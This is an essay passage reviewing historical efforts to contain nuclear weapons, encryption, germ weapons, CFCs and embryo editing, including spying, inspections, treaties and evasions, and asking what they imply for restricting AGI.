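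Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The most valuable secret was that a bomb was feasible, and the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed it to everyone. Until then, every government had to consider that it might spend a fortune and get nothing. The Soviet leadership expanded its programme immediately after the bombing.

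American officials expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said it might last up to 20 years, partly because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that a determined country could build a bomb in about five. In July 1949 American intelligence gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave 1953 as the probable date.

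Key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. Ord therefore warns that even an AI developer with security as tight as that at Los Alamos should expect its rivals to be close behind. If it planned to build a very powerful system first and make it safe just before the end, it would have almost no time for the safety work before rivals caught up. Ord concludes that safety research has to happen alongside the rest of development.

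The main objection, which he raises himself, is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and it had help from communist sympathisers who may have no modern equivalent. He replies that other convictions, such as a belief in open technology, could also motivate people to leak, and he guesses that spying will remain effective and hard to prevent.

But building a bomb took more than stolen ideas. The first Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, even though many of the ideas had reached the Soviet Union within months. Scientific work made up only about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while separating uranium made up about 60 per cent. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled some 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium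 reactor by about a year, which is roughly as much time as the spies saved, by some estimates. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but after Congress ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain too needed years to build a bomb, and it first tested one in October 1952.

Ord's rule therefore applies most directly to AI developers that lack an idea but already have the chips to use it. A rival without enough chips could learn the same idea and still be years behind, unless it also stole the finished model.

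### The Nth Country Experiment

The secret was also at risk from people who could work it out for themselves. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with few specialists could design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The laboratory hired physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience, and limited them to published sources. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had produced a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

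This is good evidence that a design becomes harder to keep secret over time. The physicists stole nothing, and there were only three in all, whereas the Manhattan Project had needed thousands of scientists. But they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of declassified research, advantages that nobody had in 1940. The laboratory also gave them the likely results of experiments they described but could not carry out. They never had to obtain nuclear material or build anything, the steps that took the most money and labour in the 1940s. The experiment therefore supports Ord on how far ideas spread, but it does not show how soon a poor country could have had a weapon.

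### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the Cold War its main users were governments, and the United States listed it as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporters of encryption products needed a licence from the State Department, and a deliberate violation could bring ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The controls helped the National Security Agency (NSA) read foreign communications.

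An attempt to keep the underlying mathematics secret had already failed. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way for people to send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ classified it. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) independently found the same method in 1977 and published it, and GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work for another twenty years.

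That left software, which officials controlled mainly by limiting the length of the key. Each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, but they generally could not sell anything much stronger abroad.

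In June 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. He gave it to friends, who posted it on American networks, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP, and convicting him would not have removed their copies.

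### Why a book could cross the border

A program is written as source code, instructions that people can read, so anyone can print it in a book. The First Amendment gives printed books strong protection, and the government did not try to stop their export. In 1994 the State Department ruled that a textbook, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, could leave the country freely, but that a floppy disk containing the code printed in it was a munition. A foreign reader could get the same program by typing in the code from the book.

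PGP's supporters took advantage of the distinction. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages to produce an international edition of a newer version, without anyone exporting a file. The work was slow but had to be done only once, because one correct copy could supply everyone else. By contrast, a smuggled spinning machine had equipped one workshop, and its owner still needed a mechanic to run it.

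The government also tried to keep access to encrypted messages under American control. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave a copy of each chip's key with the government. Two agencies would each hold half of the key and release their halves to investigators with legal authority. Privacy groups objected, and foreign buyers had no reason to want a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get the chip's encryption while defeating the feature that let investigators find the key. PGP was also free, so a voluntary system could not attract the people investigators most wanted to hear. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the plan had collapsed by 1996.

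Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it, and officials told him he would need a licence. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed in *Bernstein v. United States* that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the courts never settled how much it could restrict the publication of encryption code.

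### How the controls ended and what they delayed

By the late 1990s computers were fast enough to undermine the key limits. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had approved for civilian use in the 1970s, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could try every 56-bit key in about nine days and every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds. A 128-bit key has 2⁷² times as many possible values as a 56-bit key, so the same machine could not have tried them all in the lifetime of the universe. The foundation published the machine's design as a book too, so that people abroad could scan the code.

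Foreign companies were meanwhile selling encryption that American companies were not allowed to export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software firms complained that they were losing customers, much as British machine-makers had complained about Belgium. Online shopping also gave other businesses a reason to want strong encryption. In 1996 the government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge. In January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and let people post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government.

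The controls still had a large effect for most of the decade. They restrained large companies, which could not hide what they sold, although a determined person could still use PGP. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Most people use whatever their software provides, and PGP was hard to master. In a 1999 test, only four of twelve participants correctly signed and encrypted an email within 90 minutes. So the NSA probably gained several more years of readable foreign traffic, although nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much it was worth.

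Many websites kept supporting the weak export-grade encryption after the law ended, so that they could communicate with old browsers. In 2015 researchers scanned secure websites and found that on roughly a third of them, attackers could trick modern browsers into using the weak encryption. This put American users at risk too, 15 years after the government had given up the policy.

### What moved easily and what had to be built

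In each case people, ideas and copies crossed borders more easily than equipment did. Slater memorised how a factory worked, Fuchs passed on documents, and PGP travelled as a file. The delay depended less on the severity of the punishment than on how much the recipient still had to build. The United States executed two members of Greenglass's spy ring in 1953, years after the designs had leaked. The need for uranium, reactors and factories held the Soviet Union back for longer than the threat of punishment did. A foreign user of PGP needed only a computer, which they probably already owned.

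The restrictions also faced different opposition. British machine-makers and American software companies wanted to export and could point to foreign competitors taking their business. No comparable industry lobbied to sell atomic bombs. Officials could keep nuclear secrecy in force long after the Soviet test, while the other two policies lost support as their commercial costs became obvious.

Data centres are AI's closest equivalent to the uranium plants, so export controls on chips restrict the part of a technology that spread most slowly in the past. But a ban can encourage other countries to make the banned goods themselves, as Belgium's machine-makers did.

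All three policies were also one-sided. Britain and the United States were trying to keep an advantage that other countries wanted, so those countries had strong reason to recruit, spy and copy. When rivals agree by treaty to go without the same weapon, as in some later nuclear agreements, each has less to gain from cheating if it trusts the others to comply.

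## Treaties and bans on nuclear weapons, germ weapons, CFCs and gene-edited babies

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

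The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls later. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Soviet Union abstained when a UN commission endorsed the plan that December, and without Soviet consent it went no further. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics for the failure.

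In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and "15 or 20 or 25" during the 1970s (transcript, The American Presidency Project). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

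Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen without one, so the gap between 25 and nine does not measure what later treaties achieved. Still, only six more countries have built the bomb since he spoke, and one of them, South Africa, gave it up.

### How nuclear inspections work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

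The inspections focus on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each state tells the agency where its nuclear material is and keeps records of it. Inspectors check the records by counting and measuring the material, and they leave cameras running between visits. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

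Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they combine two methods. Quick, rough measurements of many containers would reveal a large theft from any one. To catch small thefts spread over many containers, inspectors measure a random sample much more carefully. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and someone has taken a little from ten. Checking 20 at random gives about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of those ten. Checking 40 raises the chance above 99 per cent but doubles the work. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for 90 to 95 per cent.

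Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under these safeguards. States that wanted to cheat built secret plants instead, which the original system was not designed to find. Its negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would spot such plants and that few countries could build all the necessary facilities on their own. They also thought governments would not tolerate inspectors who could go anywhere.

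Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty. South Korea and Yugoslavia did not get far. The other five had more serious programmes:

| State | What it hid | How others found out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A weapons programme, partly in buildings next to inspected ones | Inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War | UN inspectors dismantled the programme |
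| North Korea | Plutonium it had not declared | IAEA inspections in 1992 | It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | Purchases of enrichment equipment | Western intelligence on the suppliers | It gave up the programme in 2003 |
| Syria | A reactor | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed the reactor in 2007 |
| Iran | Enrichment facilities | An exile group's disclosure in 2002 | Years of sanctions and negotiation, then Israeli and American bombing in 2025 |

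The treaty's routine inspections exposed only one of these programmes, North Korea's. Iraq was the worst failure, because it came close to building a bomb while inspectors were regularly visiting a neighbouring site.

Governments responded to Iraq by drafting the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997. Acceptance is voluntary, but states that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, though the state may offer an alternative if it cannot provide access. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

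Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system but calls it nearly untested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. The system is also slow. For 2021, the agency was still checking for undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force.

### The Khan network

The most important supplier to secret nuclear weapons programmes operated from Pakistan, which is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took designs and supplier lists back to Pakistan, which used them to build its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s Khan and a network of businessmen sold equipment and designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They traded through companies in Dubai and had parts made in Malaysia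 by a firm that said it didn't know what they were for.

British and American intelligence agencies eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had a Libya-bound ship carrying enrichment parts diverted, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and he spent about five years under house arrest. How much Pakistan's government knew is still disputed. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every country to outlaw this kind of trade, whether or not it belonged to the NPT.

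The network lasted for more than 15 years, which shows how much help a private supplier can give from a country that tolerates or overlooks it. But buyers needed more than what it sold. Libya had bought a weapon design and thousands of parts, and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons program. Iran and North Korea, which had far more engineers, made much better use of what they bought.

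### North Korea's exit and South Africa's disarmament

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. They soon found that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, when American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

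Verification gave other governments 14 years' warning, but they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but feared a war that could devastate Seoul, and China was unwilling to apply enough economic pressure to threaten the North Korean government's survival. The treaty also lets a member leave with three months' notice. According to Baker, a global network of sensors has since detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

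South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). President F. W. de Klerk decided to scrap them soon after taking office in 1989. By then the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white minority government was moving towards giving up power. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk didn't reveal the bombs to parliament until 1993, after technicians had taken them apart. South Africa remains the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

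The treaty gave South Africa's government a way to prove that it had disarmed, although it did not cause the disarmament. Inspectors compared production records with the uranium that remained. Baker reports that South Africa's cooperation also helped the IAEA learn what it takes to show that a country has no hidden plants.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

Most countries without nuclear weapons never seriously tried to build any, so inspections don't explain why they have none. The expense deterred many, especially before Khan's network began selling enrichment technology. Others relied on allies. American protection made a bomb less necessary for West Germany and Japan, and the United States ended secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan by threatening to withdraw support. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival programmes, set up joint inspections in 1991, years before either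 joined the NPT.

Membership figures also overstate the treaty's effect, because countries that wanted the bomb could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by accounting for how willing each country already was to join such agreements. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This statistical correction cannot fully separate the effect of a country's promise from that of its earlier intentions, but the result is evidence that the treaty itself had some effect.

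The treaty probably mattered most to countries that could have built a bomb but were not sure they needed one. Inspections gave them some assurance that their neighbours were not building one either, and membership made a secret programme riskier. The treaty also gave the United States a legal standard to cite when it pressured its allies. It could not stop a government that wanted the bomb badly enough to accept isolation. The low number of nuclear states is therefore weak evidence that a treaty alone could contain AGI, but good evidence that a treaty can help when technical difficulty and great-power pressure are already holding countries back.

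### A germ weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many members as the NPT but no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The United States had renounced its germ weapons in 1969. Its officials thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for germ weapons, so they could more easily accept a treaty that nobody could verify.

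The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, but it was expanding its own germ weapons programme as the convention took effect. Much of the work was done in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of those who ran it believed that the Americans were cheating too, and Washington had no good way under the convention to prove them wrong.

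In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a weapons accident but could not visit the city to check. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, some respected American scientists found it plausible.

The truth came from people rather than inspections. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and said the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been. Their 1994 study in *Science* showed that, on a single day, most had been in a narrow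 zone downwind of the plant.

Yeltsin's admission did not lead to reliable checks. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Members of the convention later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research. In the 2020s the State Department still accused Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

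A great power therefore hid a very large project from its treaty partners for about 17 years. The equipment had civilian uses, the staff had civilian job titles, and no foreigner had a right to inspect the facilities. The convention still had some value, since no country now openly claims a right to germ weapons, and secrecy makes them harder to test and nearly useless as a deterrent. But a country's signature is weak evidence of compliance when its government can disguise the forbidden work as ordinary industry.

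### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

The Soviet programme had the resources of a superpower. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, is the best-documented case of a private group trying to develop germ weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some recruits with science degrees. It tried repeatedly to spread disease between 1990 and 1995, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

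The cult had more success with chemicals. It built a plant to make nerve gas by the tonne, but the plant never worked as planned. It used smaller quantities to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and to carry out the subway attack the following March.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study. They found that the cult chose people more for loyalty than for expertise, that its leader kept changing plans, and that its scientists lacked practical skills they could not get from books. Money was not the main obstacle. They do not conclude that such groups will always fail. Aum learned from some of its mistakes, and Danzig and his colleagues compare the risk from groups like it to Russian roulette.

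Aum was large enough to attempt mass murder and left plenty of evidence, but the authorities did not act on it in time. By the beginning of 1995, Japanese newspapers were reporting that investigators had found traces of nerve gas near the cult's compound. The police moved cautiously because Aum was a registered religion, and making the gas was not yet a specific crime in Japan. The cult attacked the subway partly to disrupt raids that it knew were coming.

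### Illegal CFC-11 in the atmosphere

The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is much easier to check than the ban on germ weapons, because anyone who uses the gases eventually releases them. Manufacturers put CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing countries.

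The Montreal Protocol made compliance relatively cheap. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped developing countries switch to substitutes. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so staying out brought little advantage. Every country has now joined.

Governments report their own CFC production each year, and no international inspectors visit factories. But scientists measure the gases at remote stations around the world. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make foam, stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads across the globe, so a station in Hawaii can detect emissions from Asia.

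In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas illegally. The measurements suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

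The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies that summer, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues published a more precise estimate in *Nature*. They combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. Most of the increase was in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

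China's government inspected manufacturers and closed illegal plants. Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021 reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year, close to their level before the violation. Emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes.

The illegal CFC-11 production lasted for at least five years before anyone published evidence of it, and ended within about two years after that. The delay did limited harm, because the extra 13,000 tonnes a year was only about 4 per cent of global CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the 1980s. A ban can still work despite a violation on this scale if the damage builds up slowly.

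The monitoring also had gaps. Rigby and colleagues could attribute only about 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. Large parts of the world had no station close enough to show where the rest came from. And the method depends on cheats being unable to keep the gas out of the air, whereas a well-run germ weapons laboratory or a computer program may release nothing a distant sensor can measure.

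### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Editing an embryo, unlike gene therapy for a patient, makes changes that the child can pass on to later generations. Scientific bodies had advised against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and Chinese guidelines forbade it but set no penalty. Michigan Public's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) notes that He Jiankui had worked in secret. The story came out after the twins were born, when a journalist found the trial's entry in a public register.

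A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. The wider restraint on gene-edited babies comes from national laws and professional disapproval. No worldwide treaty imposes a moratorium, though Business Standard (2025) describes the reaction as a global one. A survey of 96 countries published in 2020, led by the philosopher Françoise Baylis, found that 75 prohibited implanting edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

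The American ban on gene-edited babies is unusually fragile because it depends on a clause in the annual spending bill. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that Congress has included the clause, which is roughly 100 words long, every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which makes such a trial effectively illegal. If Congress left the clause out one year, companies could apply to run these trials. Patents add a further restriction, as the Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, says its written licences prohibit using them to make heritable changes in people.

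The practical obstacles to editing embryos are at least as important as the law. An edit may reach some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can safely test only a few cells before implanting the embryo. Medical demand is also tiny, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples almost certain to pass the disorder on to every embryo. The larger market would be for taller or more intelligent children, but many genes affect these traits, and experts doubt that editing would work well.

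The obstacles to making gene-edited babies may be shrinking. Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, when a successful change can pass to every later cell. The newer technique they used may make it possible to engineer embryos, according to the Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026).

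### Companies looking for a permissive country

In 2025, several American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had been looking for places to experiment legally, including the United Arab Emirates, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned in the US*. Its backers include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Katherine Long, a *Journal* reporter, told KQED that editing embryos is legal in the Emirates.

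Preventive's executives had privately spoken of an interested couple with a genetic disease, according to a *Journal* passage reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. But the company's founder, Lucas Harrington, says that it is not working with a couple or preparing to implant an edited embryo, according to a summary by Particle News. Business Standard reports that the company has promised to publish all its findings and to hold no clinical trials until the technology is proven safe.

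Others have talked more openly about going abroad. Undark reports that a co-founder of Bootstrap Bio suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. At a meeting in California in 2025, the biologist Max Berry, who co-founded another company, suggested implanting edited embryos in a foreign country and said a well-funded team could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had estimated that May that the research needed to understand the risks would take much more than a decade. A company that skips most of that research could therefore be ready long before regulators expect it.

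So far, business problems have stopped more of these companies than the law has. Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics closed soon afterwards, for reasons that included money and internal conflict, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. In March 2026 Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States and do only research. By September the company was testing its technology on cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

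No company has announced a pregnancy from a gene-edited embryo, but the bans have not yet been tested by a method that works reliably and that many parents want. If one is developed, a single clinic in a country that allows it could treat patients from other countries. Their home governments could punish the doctors or the parents when they returned, but could not undo the change in the child.

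## What made some restrictions hold, and how AI compares

History can help predict whether limits on AGI would hold only if the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Suleyman's list favours inventions that spread, and Maas's favours ones that people delayed or abandoned, so combining the two would not show how often restrictions succeed.

Some apparent restraint is also just a lack of demand. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws lessons from the group's studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, and treats this as the biggest reason to doubt those lessons. It is unclear who could have collected the money that society gave up. A vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more by selling two months earlier, and no power company can charge for cleaner air. The actual incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than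 to $1 trillion. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the profits from AI more easily, so these cases may overstate how readily they would give up AI.

The opposite mistake is to overlook that restraint can itself weaken demand for a technology. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to cut costs. Someone who looks only at today's prices might conclude that nuclear power was never attractive.

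### What counts as a case, and as success

Even for a single technology, the success rate of containment depends on how success is defined. If success means that a country has no nuclear weapons, the rate is about 95 per cent, because only nine of the 193 UN members have them. If it means that a weapons programme ended without a bomb, the rate is roughly 70 per cent, because ten of the 31 to 38 programmes that states considered or began produced one. If it means that nobody ever builds the weapon, containment failed in 1945.

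How well restrictions on AGI need to hold depends on how much harm one system could do. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. If so, controls as strict as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

Researchers also disagree about which cases to include. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody might have expected to gain a lot and held back because of harm to others. That excludes weapons that governments abandoned as too expensive, which Maas includes. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the think tank RAND, calls the birth of the first gene-edited babies a failure of governance because a scientist broke existing rules. Someone who looked instead at how few such babies have been born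 could call the same restrictions a success so far.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, has the most systematic collection of cases. They tried to cover every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one, and found 24. They counted some more than once because the technology changed so much over time, which makes 29 episodes. States reached some kind of arms control agreement in 22 of these, although in three of the 22 the victors of a war imposed it on the losers.

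That is less encouraging than it looks, because the agreements often limited only the number of weapons or where countries could put them. Machine guns and warships count as cases with agreements, yet both spread around the world. Vaynman and Volpe also left out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors and electricity, which no arms control agreement has limited. This was reasonable because states gained little from limiting them, but including them would have lowered the success rate. AI has more in common with electricity than with a torpedo, so their cases include no close precedent for it.

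### Conditions that favour restraint

Restrictions are easier to enforce when a technology depends on a few suppliers, expensive equipment or facilities that outsiders can see. Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that only nuclear technology combines serious risks, dual use, high barriers to entry and physical assets that governments can control. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get a technology and when one country's cheating gives others a reason to cheat.

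People also give up a technology more easily when they can do without it. This was true of CFCs and embryo editing, and of germ weapons for a country that had nuclear weapons. These are weak precedents for AI, which governments think could determine who dominates the next century.

Moral disapproval can restrain even profitable work, especially when regulations reinforce it. AI Impacts notes that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, which makes them cautious for decades. Scientists have the most influence while their field is new and small. In the 1970s, researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules that let the work resume. Vermeer thinks agreement was easier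 because the participants discussed specific hazards and mostly avoided wider ethical disputes.

Taboos can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Agreement among the strongest states matters too, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. But the United States and the Soviet Union both saw dangers in an anti-satellite arms race and still failed to stop it. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this failure to the technology itself.

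### Telling military from civilian use

One of the two variables in their theory is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they put it and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or germs for weapons.

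Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper. If military and civilian uses look alike, other countries need intrusive inspections to tell them apart. If the technology is also highly integrated, those inspections could expose unrelated military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

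| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements in 16 of 16, such as warships and aircraft, usually with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements in 3 of 6, including nuclear and chemical weapons, with intrusive inspections | An agreement in 1 of 5, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

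The best evidence comes from two technologies that changed category while the same two superpowers were negotiating. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme, so the Americans wanted inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites, so American negotiators stopped asking for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

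By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about other military and civilian systems.

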